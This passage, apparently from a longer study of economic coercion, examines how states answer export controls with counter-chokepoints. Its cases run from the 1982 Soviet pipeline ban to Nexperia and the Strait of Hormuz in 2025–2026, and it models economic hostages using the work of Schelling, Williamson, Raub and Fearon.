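In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was building a pipeline to carry Siberian gas about 4,500 kilometres to Western Europe. The pumping stations needed large turbines, whose rotors were designed by General Electric. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Ronald Reagan barred American companies from selling equipment for the pipeline. Several European manufacturers built turbines under General Electric licences, so in June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to them and to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. The extension was an early measure similar to the foreign direct product rule.

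America's allies resisted its ban on equipment for the Soviet gas pipeline because they wanted both the gas and the orders. Britain used a 1980 law to direct its companies to carry out their contracts. France ordered the French subsidiary of an American compressor maker to deliver, and West Germany and Italy backed their own manufacturers. Washington barred the firms that shipped from receiving American oil and gas equipment. Reagan lifted the ban on 13 November 1982, less than five months after extending it, and the pipeline was carrying gas to Western Europe by 1984.

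The economic harm to the United States was small. General Electric lost about $175 million in orders, and Caterpillar lost a sale of pipelaying machines worth about $90 million to its Japanese rival Komatsu. Reagan's own ban caused those losses, since no European government had withheld any goods. Four allies openly ignored the ban, and Washington could not replace their compliance because the factories were in Europe. Their refusal lowered $V$ in the earlier formula, the value to the sender of keeping its measure, because the ban would not stop the pipeline without them.

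Reagan could point to other reasons for lifting the ban. He announced that the allies had agreed to tighten controls on strategic technology and review their credit to the Soviet bloc, although France said the same day that it was not a party to any agreement. Poland had also just announced that it would free the union leader Lech Wałęsa. These reasons probably helped Reagan back down without seeming to, but they seem unlikely to have been enough if the Europeans had been obeying the ban.

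### Japan's chip chemicals and South Korea's answer, 2019

In July 2019 Japan began requiring a separate licence for each shipment to South Korea of three chemicals used to make chips and displays. South Korea bought from Japan more than 90% of its fluorinated polyimide and photoresist (the light-sensitive coating used in lithography) and about 44% of its hydrogen fluoride. Japan cited lax South Korean export controls, but most observers saw the move as retaliation for South Korean court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans for forced labour during the Second World War.

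South Korea's government removed Japan from its list of trusted trading partners, as Japan had done to South Korea, and complained to the World Trade Organization. Its citizens boycotted Japanese beer, clothes and holidays. South Korean visits to Japan fell from 7.5 million in 2018 to 5.6 million in 2019, which hurt resort towns but not the industries with the most influence over Japan's government. In August 2019, South Korea announced that it would leave an agreement to share military intelligence with Japan.

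This last threat got the most attention, mainly from the United States, which relied on the agreement to coordinate with both countries over North Korea. Hours before the agreement was to expire in November, South Korea kept it in force and Japan agreed to resume talks on export controls. A month later Japan slightly eased the rules for photoresist. The other restrictions on the chemicals lasted until March 2023, when a new South Korean president offered to compensate the forced labourers from a Korean fund. South Korea therefore conceded more than Japan did on the original dispute.

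American mediation explains the small gains of 2019 at least as well as the boycott does. South Korea had what looked like a counter-chokepoint, since Samsung and SK hynix made around 70% of the world's supply of the main type of computer memory. But it never withheld memory, which would have hurt its own largest exporters. Japan also had another possible supplier in the American firm Micron, which had a memory factory in Hiroshima.

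Japan's pressure was not very effective either. Japan approved enough shipments to keep South Korean chip factories running, while South Korean companies bought photoresist from Belgium and began purifying more hydrogen fluoride at home. Japan's chemical makers permanently lost some of their sales to South Korea.

### Russian gas, 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its currency reserves and expelled several of its banks from SWIFT. Russia, which had supplied about 45% of the European Union's gas imports in 2021, then cut gas deliveries to Europe in stages. Ruggi considers this the clearest example of retaliation with a counter-chokepoint. Russia cut off Poland and Bulgaria in April 2022, reduced the flow through the Nord Stream 1 pipeline to 40% of capacity in June and 20% in July, and stopped it by early September.

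The EU kept its sanctions and added to them despite the harm. European gas reached about €340 per megawatt-hour in late August, compared with a normal price of around €20 before 2021. Germany nationalised its largest gas importer to keep it from collapsing, and European governments set aside more than €600 billion to protect households and businesses from energy bills.

Europe found substitutes for Russian gas sooner than Moscow seems to have expected. European buyers outbid Asian ones for liquefied gas, households and factories used almost a fifth less gas than usual, and by November 2022 storage was about 95% full. A mild winter helped. Russia's retaliation seemed to cost it little at first, because it drove up the price of gas and raised Russia's gas revenue that year. But most of Russia's pipelines ran west, and it couldn't redirect the gas. In 2023 the state gas company, Gazprom, reported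 its first annual loss in more than twenty years.

A dispute over a Nord Stream turbine that summer shows why Europe had little reason to concede. The turbine had gone to Montreal for repair, and Canadian sanctions blocked its return. Gazprom blamed the missing turbine for the June cut in gas flow. In July Canada granted an exemption at Germany's request, but Gazprom raised new objections, didn't take the turbine back, and cut the flow again before the end of the month. A full cut-off now looked about as likely after a concession as without one ($r$ was close to $p$ in the earlier formula).

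The rival explanation is that no amount of lost gas would have been enough. European governments saw the invasion as a threat to their own security, so $V$ was very high. Russia may also have cared more about weakening support for arming Ukraine than about ending the sanctions. Its demands were vague until September, when the Kremlin's spokesman linked the return of full supplies to the lifting of sanctions.

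Russia gained more from Europe's dependence on its gas before it cut supplies. In March 2022 the EU left Gazprombank connected to SWIFT so that European companies could keep paying for gas, and it did not ban Russian pipeline gas. This fits the expectation that counter-threats deter new measures more easily than they remove existing ones. Once the gas had stopped, Europe had much less reason to avoid such measures.

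### Nexperia, 2025

Nexperia is a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, Wingtech. It makes basic chips, often for a few cents each, that go into cars, phones and solar panels. At the end of September 2025, the new American subsidiaries rule brought Nexperia under the same restrictions as Wingtech, which was already on the entity list. A day later, the Dutch government took control over Nexperia's main decisions, as Bits&Chips' *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia* reports. The government denied acting under American pressure, according to DutchNews.nl (2026).

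The official reason was that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, had been improperly moving money, technology and other assets abroad. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) says the order was meant to keep production available to Europe in an emergency, and that nobody had used the law since 1952. Separately, some of Nexperia's directors went to an Amsterdam court, which suspended Zhang and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in the company under an administrator.

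In October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. The company's European factories make only half-finished chips, most of which go to China for final processing (DutchNews.nl, 2025). China therefore controlled a late step in making a cheap, ordinary part. Carmakers could in principle buy similar chips elsewhere, but they have to test a new part before using it in a car. In mid-October, DutchNews.nl's *Minister to talk with China to lift export ban on Nexperia chips* (2025) warned of a worldwide shortage within weeks. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico before the end of the month and later estimated that the disruption would cut its annual profit by about 150 billion yen, roughly $1 billion.

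On 19 November the economics minister, Vincent Karremans, suspended his order. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) considers pressure from the car industry a possible reason. But China had begun to ease its ban earlier that month, after promising the United States as part of the truce that it would let Nexperia's exports resume. The Dutch government called the easing a "show of goodwill" and credited it to the American deal. The truce had also suspended the subsidiaries rule, from which the Dutch had been trying to get Nexperia exempted. The Netherlands may have backed down because of China's ban, but it may also have needed the order less by then.

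China got less than it wanted. The court's restrictions on Wingtech stayed in place, and the minister's order played no role in them, according to a notice on the Dutch judiciary's website, Rechtspraak.nl. Nexperia also still had to report to the government, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention*. At the end of December, China's Commerce Ministry was still telling the Dutch to "immediately correct" their mistake (Techzine's *Nexperia live blog*). Karremans could suspend his own order, but he could not give Wingtech its shares back, because a Dutch minister can't overrule a court. Counter-coercion may work poorly against a measure that the government under pressure has no power to withdraw.

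The dispute then moved to the courts in both countries. CMS's *Europe's chip crisis* (2026) reports that the Amsterdam court ordered a full investigation in February 2026 and upheld its restrictions, by which time carmakers had found ways around the shortage. A Chinese court froze about $318 million of assets belonging to Nexperia and another Dutch company (China Daily, *Dutch chip firm assets frozen by China court*, 2026). Nexperia is now seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three others for building a competing supply chain in China (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). By mid-November, Wingtech's shares had lost more than 70% of their value in 2026 (Yicai Global, *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*, 2026). The ban did little harm to the Chinese state, but the company it was meant to help has done badly.

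### The Strait of Hormuz, 2026

Iran used force to create a chokepoint over its neighbours' oil. About a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied gas normally passes close to Iran's coast, through the Strait of Hormuz. After the United States and Israel began an air war against Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran attacked merchant ships and declared the strait closed. The price of Brent crude, the main international benchmark, passed $100 a barrel on 8 March and peaked at $126.

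Washington made its first concessions within weeks. To bring prices down, it eased sanctions on Russian oil in March and lifted them on about 140 million barrels of Iranian oil, which, as Fishman remarks, meant funding its enemy in wartime. He also believes the closure forced Washington to change its war aims. A ceasefire in April was supposed to reopen the strait. Pakistan's mediation and American reluctance to fight a long war may also have contributed to the ceasefire.

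The US Navy responded by blockading Iranian ports from 13 April, which took away Iran's advantage of still being able to export its own oil. The two presidents signed a memorandum in June to end both blockades, but it collapsed in July after more attacks on ships, and the American blockade resumed. In August Iran was short of fuel at home (Al-Monitor's *Iran, Qatar hold Hormuz talks as US blockade chokes Iran oil imports* (2026)).

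By late September the United States and Iran each wanted the other to give up its leverage first, according to *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (The Straits Times, 2026). The former American negotiator Dennis Ross said the blockade was "strangling" the Iranians. Iran was ready to move its demand for transit fees out of the main agreement because ending the blockade had become more urgent. *Iran Hormuz Talks Stall as Oil Tops $116* (Hislop, 2026) reports that a month later Iran's ambassador to Pakistan said his country had offered to reopen the strait in return for an end to the blockade, and that an Iranian news agency denied there was any new offer.

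Iran's leverage was also shrinking. By mid-October the Middle East was exporting about 24 million barrels of oil a day by all routes, slightly more than before the war, although shipments through the strait were still about 18% lower. Brent crude was still above $116 a barrel in late October, but in mid-November it was falling as exports recovered, according to The Star's *Iran says path to US deal is open as oil falls* (2026). It closed at $94.79 on 1 December, and Trump said Washington no longer saw a need for an agreement with Iran (EconoTimes' *Brent Settles at $94.79 as Hormuz Shipping Risks Lift Oil Prices* (2026)).

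Iran may still gain a recognised role in managing the Strait of Hormuz, which it lacked before the war, if a permanent arrangement with Oman takes effect. In August, Al-Monitor judged in *Iran-Oman deal over Hormuz takes shape as war-weary US looks on* (2026) that the Trump administration was ready to accept joint Iranian and Omani management of the strait. The two countries have since agreed on a shipping route, but Hilotin (2026), in *Iran, Oman move closer to Hormuz shipping 'deal'*, found no evidence that a permanent arrangement had taken effect.

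Violence is a poor tool for switching supply on and off. When Iran announced in April that commercial ships could pass, only 13 tankers went through before it closed the strait again a day later. An official who approves an export licence can be fairly sure that the goods will leave, but Iran had to persuade shipowners and their insurers that it would not shoot, and somebody would have to clear the mines it had laid. Using force also invites a forceful response. Ruggi gives the older example of Japan, which attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 after the United States had cut off its oil.

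### Leverage left unused

In April 2018 the US Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, for seven years. ZTE had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. It depended on American parts, including Qualcomm's chips, and within weeks it announced that its main business had stopped. Fishman writes that ZTE survived because Xi Jinping personally asked Trump for a reprieve. In return, ZTE had to pay a $1 billion fine, set aside $400 million against future violations, replace its board and accept American compliance monitors.

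China had leverage but no ready response. It already dominated rare-earth refining, and its regulators were holding up Qualcomm's $44 billion purchase of the Dutch chipmaker NXP. But it had no general export-control law until 2020, and the merger review gave it leverage over only one company. The purchase collapsed that July without Chinese approval, after ZTE had already settled. The case suggests that a near-monopoly is not much use in an emergency if officials haven't prepared a way to use it. But China might have held back for other reasons. It was trying to avoid a wider trade war, and a request was less risky than a threat.

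Fishman instead concludes that the United States can force China to back down if it is willing to bear some economic pain. That was easier to believe in 2018, when China could not yet inflict much on Americans. The reprieve also shows that governments sometimes get relief without making threats. Trump wanted a trade deal and Chinese help with North Korea, and he may have thought he could ask for a favour in return later.

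The European Union's anti-coercion law took effect in December 2023, after China had blocked Lithuanian goods because Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under its own name. The law applies when a foreign government uses or threatens trade or investment measures to interfere in the decisions of the EU or one of its members. The European Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case. Then a qualified majority of member states, usually 55% of them with 65% of the population, has to agree that coercion has occurred. If talks fail, the EU can restrict imports, exports, services, investment, patents and access to public contracts. It could therefore respond to a tariff on European cars by limiting American cloud companies.

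In January 2026 Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs of 10% from 1 February, rising to 25% in June, unless Denmark sold Greenland to the United States. France called for the EU to use its Anti-Coercion Instrument, and governments discussed reviving a list of tariffs on €93 billion of American goods. The EU had not started the procedure for using the instrument when Trump dropped the threat four days after making it and announced the outline of an understanding with NATO's secretary-general.

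This could be a success for deterrence, since Trump gave up his demand when retaliation was only under discussion. But American share prices had just fallen sharply, and Fishman emphasises that Americans broadly opposed the threats. He calls low tolerance for pain the United States' main weakness in economic conflicts. European retaliation would have added to that pain, so its deterrent effect is hard to separate from the effects of the market fall and public opposition. In any case, the instrument might not have been usable in time, because Trump had given Europe two weeks and the Commission's examination alone could have taken four months.

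### Suppliers caught between Washington and Beijing

The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan control some of the most important steps in making AI chips, and each sells to both the United States and China. They can withhold goods from China, but they are more likely to put pressure on the United States by withholding cooperation, as the Europeans did in 1982.

Dutch leverage comes from ASML. The Dutch government has never licensed the export of an EUV machine to China, and since 2023 it has also restricted some older machines. The United States needed Dutch cooperation because no American company could have replaced the Dutch supply or stopped it alone. When the United States tightened its rules on chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan from the part covering foreign-made machines. The exemption was a concession to both countries, though they got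 it by having similar controls of their own. But the United States and China can both hurt ASML, which makes the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego and earned more than a third of its 2024 revenue in China.

Japan supplies about 90% of the world's most advanced photoresist, and one Japanese company, Tokyo Electron, sells nearly all the machines that apply it. A cut-off would hurt chipmakers quickly because photoresist spoils within months, so they can't store years of supply. But Japan would take a large risk by threatening China with one, since Japanese carmakers still need Chinese dysprosium and terbium.

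South Korea's leverage comes from high-bandwidth memory, which American AI companies need and which Washington stops it from selling to China. But Samsung and SK hynix each make around 40% of one of their main types of memory in Chinese factories. Those factories need Beijing's goodwill to operate and Washington's permission to import equipment, so South Korea can hardly threaten either side without putting the factories at risk.

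Taiwan makes nearly all leading-edge chips but depends on the United States for its defence, so a threat to withhold chips from American customers would be hard to believe. It has tried restricting sales to a smaller opponent, South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's office there. Taiwan announced the restrictions in September 2025 and suspended them two days later, after South Africa offered talks. Withholding chips from China risks a military response. Ruggi considers whether China might try to seize Taiwan's chip industry if it lost access to the chips, although TSMC would be unlikely to survive an invasion.

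These countries would be much stronger if they acted together. Ruggi cites work by the political scientist Victor Cha, who found that many victims of Chinese pressure could apply counter-chokepoints if they pooled what they control. The same reasoning would apply to American pressure, and four European governments did hold out against it together in 1982. When the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, European governments created a barter system called INSTEX to keep trade with Iran going. But it completed very few transactions, because most companies would rather lose Iranian customers than American ones. ASML and TSMC are closer to the INSTEX case, since both rely on American technology and customers. Their governments can probably delay or narrow an American rule, but openly refusing it would be much harder.

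### Scoring the cases

The table scores the side that struck back. The last row is the US-China dispute over rare earths.

| Case | No quick substitute | Low cost to the side striking back | Fast harm | Influential losers | Machinery to switch supply | Believable promise to restore | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European allies against the United States, 1982 | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Ban lifted |
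| South Korea against Japan, 2019 | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Talks and slight easing |
| Russia against the EU, 2022 | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Sanctions kept and extended |
| China against the Netherlands, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Order suspended, court measures kept |
| Iran against the United States, 2026 | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Temporary concessions, no settlement |
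| China against the United States, 2025 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Newest controls suspended |

Fast harm and influential losers do not distinguish the successes from the failures. Russia and Iran had both and did more damage than anyone else in the table, while the Europeans won in 1982 with almost no direct harm. The lack of a quick substitute distinguishes them best, with a "yes" in only the three clearest successes. A low cost and a believable promise also distinguish them fairly well, since both were missing in the two cases where enormous harm achieved little that lasted.

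Several of these scores are open to dispute, and small changes would break the pattern. Russia gets only "partly" for substitutes because we know Europe got through the winter, but in August 2022 many European officials would have answered "yes". Russia's costs also looked low in 2022, when high prices were filling its treasury. China's score for Nexperia could drop to "partly", because carmakers found other chips within a few months. The 1982 row may not belong in the table, since the Europeans weren't withholding a good. The table leaves out Japan's 2010 rare-earth dispute with China because it is unclear how serious the embargo was.

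The successes are also not independent. The two Chinese rows partly reflect a single bargain, because Nexperia's exports resumed under the same truce that suspended the American subsidiaries rule. Without the pipeline case, almost all the evidence of success would come from one country in one year.

A bigger problem is that the size of the demand explains the results about as well as any of the six conditions. The Netherlands gave up only an emergency order and the United States only a month-old rule, while Russia wanted Europe to drop its response to an invasion and Iran was fighting a war. South Korea is the only peacetime failure in the table, and its counter-pressure was weak on nearly every condition. No row combines a strong counter-threat with a large demand in peacetime, which is the combination China would need if it wanted to remove American controls on chipmaking equipment.

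The table covers only six of the 729 possible combinations of three scores on six conditions. It can't show that any condition is necessary or how often counter-threats work, but it can rule out some simple claims. Russia's failure shows that severe harm doesn't guarantee concessions, even when it falls on powerful industries. The pipeline dispute suggests that a country can sometimes defeat a measure just by refusing to help enforce it, which is probably a more useful precedent for the Netherlands and Japan than anything Russia or Iran has done.

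## Economic hostages and when they support an agreement

In the disputes covered so far, governments used chokepoints to get concessions from each other. The same dependence might also help two rivals keep an agreement, because each would have something to lose by breaking it. Rulers once created this kind of risk deliberately. To convince an enemy that he would keep a truce, a king could send his son or daughter to live at the enemy's court, where the child's safety depended on his keeping it.

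Schelling (1980) discussed the use of hostages to secure agreements in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. He thought that modern students of international affairs relied too much on trust and good faith, and could learn from societies that had to manage without them. A promise between governments is hard to enforce because no court can punish the government that breaks it, and the other government may never find out. A hostage helps only with the first problem, since the government holding it must still detect a breach before it can punish one.

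One of Schelling's examples was a plan to send every American five-year-old to kindergarten in the Soviet Union, with each new class arriving before the last one left. The United States would then surely never start a nuclear war, but Schelling doubted that Moscow could be fully confident of this. Kings who gave hostages had the same problem, because an enemy holding a king's daughter could always wonder whether the king secretly disliked her.

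Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* describes a hostage holder who overestimated what the hostage was worth to the other side. During England's twelfth-century civil war, King Stephen was besieging Newbury Castle, and its commander, John Marshal, promised to surrender if no help came within three days. John gave his son William as a hostage, then used the time to bring in troops and supplies. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John answered that he still had the hammer and anvil to make more sons. Stephen couldn't bring himself to carry out the threat, and by then doing so would have gained him nothing.

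### Why anyone would offer a hostage

The economist Oliver Williamson introduced the idea of hostages to the study of business contracts. In *Credible Commitments*, Williamson (1983) distinguished commitments, which support an exchange, from threats, which one side uses to gain an advantage over a rival. Both usually depend on investments that are hard to undo. Washington and Beijing have mostly used their chokepoints as threats, which leaves open whether the same chokepoints could serve as commitments.

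Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, considers a supplier that needs special tools to make a part for one buyer. The buyer may cancel after the supplier has paid for the tools. Suppose, for illustration, that the tools cost $10 per part and production costs another $30. The price at which the buyer can resell the part is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100.

In Williamson's model, if the buyer can cancel for free, the supplier has to recover the cost of its tools from the orders that go ahead. It breaks even at a price of $50, and the buyer cancels half the time. If the buyer instead offers a hostage by agreeing to forfeit $10 whenever it cancels, the supplier breaks even at $40. The buyer then goes ahead whenever the part is worth more than $30 to it, which is 70% of the time, and its average profit rises from $12.50 to $14.50.

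Two firms can also give each other hostages by trading in both directions. Each builds a plant to supply the other. The plant couldn't easily serve anyone else and would lose much of its value if the trade stopped, so each firm would lose by walking away. Williamson points out that neither firm has to hand anything over, since each keeps its own plant.

In 1986 the economists Beth and Robert Yarbrough applied the idea of economic hostages to trade agreements between governments. Such agreements have to be self-enforcing, and the Yarbroughs saw reciprocity and two-country deals as ways to achieve this. For example, if two countries open their markets to each other, companies in both build factories and sales networks for foreign customers. A government that later breaks the deal puts its own exporters' investments at risk.

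### What a hostage does, and how much it must be worth

The sociologist Werner Raub and his co-authors identified three effects of a hostage. *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub 2009) illustrates them with an employer who pays to train a worker and worries that the worker will then leave for a better job. The worker could sign a contract to repay part of the cost if he quits early, or he could buy a house near the office.

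Both the contract and the house lower the worker's gain from leaving, an effect Raub calls binding. The contract also compensates the employer, while the house does not. But buying the house signals something about whether the worker expects other offers, because a worker who expects none gives up less by buying it. Raub reports that compensation strongly affected trust in experiments.

Binding is the effect that matters most for enforcement. Suppose that a party gets $R$ by keeping an agreement and $T$ by cheating, so its gain from cheating is $G = T - R$. If it cheats, it may lose a hostage that it values at $H$. Call the chance of this $q$, meaning the chance that the other side both detects the cheating and punishes it. Cheating is then worth $T - qH$ on average, and the party does better to keep its word if

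$$qH > G$$

In Raub's simplest model, a cheater always loses the hostage, so $q$ is 1 and the hostage only has to be worth more than the gain from cheating. In practice, a cheater may go undetected or unpunished. With a gain of 5 and a hostage worth 8, the chance of detection and punishment must exceed 5/8, or 62.5%, to deter cheating. If the chance is only 50%, the average loss is 4, which is less than the gain.

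| Value of the hostage | Chance of detection and punishment needed, for a gain of 5 |
|---|---|
| 4 | No chance is high enough |
| 8 | 62.5% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 10% |

Parties can manage with a small hostage by dividing the agreement into steps, as Schelling suggests for partners who don't trust each other. If a party could gain only 1 by cheating at each of five steps, a hostage worth 8 would restrain it with a 12.5% chance of detection and punishment at each step. But small violations are usually harder to detect than large ones.

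The table might suggest that governments should simply offer enormous hostages. But a party can also lose a hostage without cheating, because of a false accusation or a quarrel about something else. If the chance of that is $e$, the condition becomes

$$(q-e)H > G$$

since only the extra risk from cheating can discourage it. The difference between $q$ and $e$ plays the same part here as the difference between $p$ and $r$ did in the formula for counter-threats. With a 10% chance of losing the hostage while behaving well, $q$ must exceed 72.5% in the example. The risk also limits how much a party will offer. If an agreement is worth 3 to it, a hostage worth 40 would cost it 4 on average even if it never cheated, and it would do better to stay out. Raub finds an upper limit of this kind whenever an honest party might lose its hostage.

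### Hostages that the holder wants to keep

Williamson warns that the holder of a hostage may be the one who cheats. If a buyer leaves a valuable deposit, the supplier could provoke a breach or use a technicality to claim it. He advises a king who loves two daughters equally to send the plainer one as a hostage, because the enemy will be less tempted to keep her. Friedman makes the same point with a contract for rice. A cash deposit gives the seller a reason to keep the money and sell the rice to someone else, but the buyer's eldest son is of no use to the seller. Choosing a hostage that the holder doesn't value conflicts with using it as compensation, because anything that would compensate a victim of cheating is also worth seizing from an honest partner.

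Magnets do fairly well on this test. If China closes American car plants by withholding magnets, it doesn't acquire the plants, and it loses some magnet sales. But it might still gain if Chinese carmakers won those plants' customers. Williamson thinks the danger of seizure is greatest when the holder could enter the other side's business, and China already makes cars.

Advanced chips are a less effective hostage. Washington restricts their sale to China because it doesn't want China to have them, so it would welcome an excuse to end continued access. Chinese officials may reasonably expect to lose that access whether or not they keep an agreement. In the formula, $e$ would then be close to $q$, and the threat of losing chips would do little to stop China from cheating. Older chips work better because American companies want to sell them and officials have been more willing to allow it.

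### Are two chokepoints a pair of hostages?

If China can stop American factories by withholding magnets, it holds their output hostage. The United States has a similar hold over Chinese companies that need foreign chips and chipmaking equipment. These hostages appear similar to those of Williamson's two firms, which each keep their own plant. But they differ from hostages that two governments would choose to exchange, and most of the differences make them less reliable.

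Nobody chose these economic hostages to guarantee a promise, so their value is unrelated to what either side could gain by breaking an agreement. Losing Chinese gallium would probably cost the United States too little to restrain its government, while losing rare earths could cost so much that a government would hesitate to leave that hostage in a rival's hands. The two sides also have not agreed which acts would trigger a cut-off, so each could claim that the other had cut off supplies without justification.

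Accidental dependence is also a poor signal of good faith. A worker who buys a house shows that he means to stay, but the United States showed no good faith by losing its magnet industry over several decades. It might send a signal by staying dependent when it could end its dependence, but Beijing would struggle to tell that choice from a delay in building new refineries.

Private companies bear much of the loss. A king who broke his word put his own child in danger, but a defence official who decides to violate an agreement may never have to answer to the carmaker that runs out of magnets. $H$ depends on how much the government minds the loss, which could be much less than the loss itself. The companies may lobby their government to keep the agreement, which would raise $H$ again. But the rival would have to judge how much influence the companies have, which is harder than judging whether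 the king loves his daughter.

Companies also complicate matters for the country holding the hostage. If Washington accused China of breaking its promise, ASML and the Dutch government might disagree and refuse to withhold lithography machines. Returning a hostage can be just as difficult, as a Dutch court's control over Wingtech's shares in Nexperia showed.

A country can also use a chokepoint to back any demand. China could withhold magnets over tariffs, chips, Taiwan or a broken agreement, and once it has cut off the supply over one of these, it can't threaten to do so over another. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a trade quarrel will cut off the supply during the life of an agreement. A cheater then has something to lose in only 70% of cases. A hostage worth 8 is effectively worth 5.6 to the agreement, and the chance of detection and punishment must rise from 62.5% to 89% to deter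 cheating. If the chance of a quarrel reaches 37.5%, even certain punishment is not enough.

Governments could promise not to use a particular supply as leverage in other disputes, but that promise would itself need enforcing. They would also give up a tool that has proved useful.

Withholding a supply also hurts the country that holds it. Some harm is useful because it discourages that country from cutting off the supply without good reason. Too much makes its threat to punish cheating less credible, and the other side's chokepoint adds to the harm. If the United States caught China cheating and cut off its chips, China could respond by cutting off magnets. The magnet supply, a hostage meant to keep the United States honest, would then also protect China from punishment.

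For this reason, two hostages may enforce an agreement less well than the condition for each party suggests. The chance $q$ is the chance of detecting a violation multiplied by the chance that the victim then acts on it. If detection is 90% likely but the victim would punish only 60% of the violations it detected, $q$ is 54%, and a hostage worth 8 no longer prevents cheating for a gain of 5. China has not yet retaliated for the American remote-access rule of November 2026, which gives some reason for concern. It may still do so, and the truce is looser than a treaty, but a government tempted to cheat would notice the delay.

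A government might punish cheating anyway, to protect its reputation, if the violation is clear and public. It is less likely to do so when the evidence is secret or disputed, because it would suffer the full damage of a trade war and other countries might not believe that it had been wronged.

Finally, a government can use a chokepoint more than once, whereas a ruler who killed a hostage had nothing left to threaten. An official can, for example, delay a tenth of the licences for a month and then release them. The government can therefore match the punishment to the offence and reverse it if the accusation turns out to be false, which makes small violations easier to punish than they would be with a human hostage.

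The drawback is that neither side fully gets its hostage back. Even after the agreement ends or a violator returns to compliance, the holder can stop the supply again to press a new demand. Each cut-off also gives the buyer a stronger reason to find another source, which would leave the holder with little leverage.

### The nuclear comparison

Schelling described the nuclear "balance of terror" between the United States and the Soviet Union as an exchange of every conceivable hostage, since each government could destroy the other's population without taking anyone prisoner. He added that this holds only if the balance is stable, meaning that neither side can use a surprise attack to destroy the other's ability to strike back.

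Stability depends on the kind of weapon. An exposed bomber has to take off before the enemy destroys it, so its owner may be tempted to strike first, and the enemy may be tempted to strike before that. The owner of a missile submarine that nobody can find loses nothing by waiting. Schelling therefore thought that even as the United States tried hard to detect Soviet submarines, it should perhaps hope that detecting them was impossible. On this view, arms control should protect each side's ability to retaliate.

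Cutting off a supply first does little to stop the other side from responding. The magnet shortage of 2025, for example, didn't stop the US government from restricting chip-design software. Neither government has to use its chokepoint early for fear of suddenly losing it, although a side that has quietly stockpiled supplies can choose a moment when retaliation will hurt it less.

But the hostage is much smaller with mutual chokepoints than with nuclear deterrence. If a country would lose 10,000 in a nuclear war on the scale used above, any chance of punishment above 0.05% would outweigh a gain of 5, so deterrence could work even if governments had considerable doubt that the other side would retaliate. With a hostage worth 8, the same doubt would make cheating worthwhile. Mutual chokepoints therefore need much better detection and much firmer resolve than nuclear deterrence does.

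Nuclear hostages also supported a simple understanding that neither side would attack the other, and any breach would have been obvious. They were of little use for enforcing more detailed promises, because hardly anyone would have believed a threat to launch missiles over an arms-control violation. A chokepoint is better suited to punishing such a violation because a government can use it in small amounts, but someone still has to detect the violation. Schelling noted that if cheating is undetectable, even guaranteed punishment can't enforce a promise.

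Chokepoints also act more slowly than nuclear weapons, which makes them safer. Schelling worried that a false alarm could start a nuclear war before either side had time to establish the facts. A country that loses its supply of magnets usually has some weeks of stock, during which its diplomats can dispute the accusation. But the delay also helps a country that really is cheating, because it may be able to finish what it started before the shortage hurts.

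Schelling also saw defence as a way of taking hostages back. A country that builds shelters for its population has less to lose from an attack, so he suggested that an agreement to limit defences might work better than one to limit weapons. The economic equivalents of shelters are stockpiles and new suppliers. A treaty restricting them would be hard to justify to the public, since they also protect against earthquakes, wars elsewhere and ordinary business failures.

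### Long horizons make terms harder to agree

Even without hostages, a government may keep an agreement because cheating could end the other side's cooperation and the future benefits that come with it. Political scientists call this the shadow of the future, and many of them had concluded that a longer shadow makes cooperation more likely. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) showed that a longer shadow can also make cooperation harder. Two governments have to agree on a deal before they can enforce it, and the longer the deal will last, the more each can gain by holding out for better terms.

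In his model, two states first bargain over two possible deals, one favouring each state. Both lose something every year they go without a deal, and the bargaining ends when one gives in. In the enforcement phase that follows, either state can cheat and profit until the other notices, at which point cooperation ends for good.

Let $z$ be what a state gets each year from the deal, $a$ what it would get each year by cheating, and $c$ what it loses each year without cooperation. Let $\Delta$ be the time before the other side detects the cheating and responds, and $r$ the discount rate, which is low if the state cares a lot about the future. The state will keep the deal if

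$$r\Delta \le \ln\frac{a+c}{a-z}$$

When states give more weight to future losses, a deal can hold even if cheating takes longer to detect. The state with the worse terms is harder to deter from cheating because it has less to lose if the deal collapses. If both states would suffer equally without a deal, a lopsided deal is therefore harder to enforce than an equal one.

The same discount rate affects the bargaining. Let the deal be worth 1 a year to the two states together, with the favoured state getting $x$ and the other getting $y$. If neither gives in at once, the average time until agreement is

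$$t = \frac{x-y}{r\,[\,1+c_1+c_2-(x-y)\,]}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the two states' annual losses without a deal. The table uses illustrative numbers. The favoured state gets 0.7 and the other 0.3, each loses 0.5 a year without a deal, and cheating pays 5 a year.

| Discount rate | Slowest detection that the deal can survive | Average time to reach a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 years | 2.5 years |
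| 5% | 3.1 years | 5 years |

Halving the discount rate doubles the detection time that the deal can survive, but it also doubles the wait for a deal. The two effects match exactly because the model makes simple assumptions, including that the states have only two deals to choose from. Real negotiators can usually compromise or trade one issue for another, which might shorten the delay. But Fearon's basic reasoning doesn't depend on the numbers. A government has more reason to bargain hard over terms that will bind it for thirty years than over terms that expire in a few months. Washington and Beijing may have found it easier to extend their truce by two months at a time partly because so little depended on each extension.

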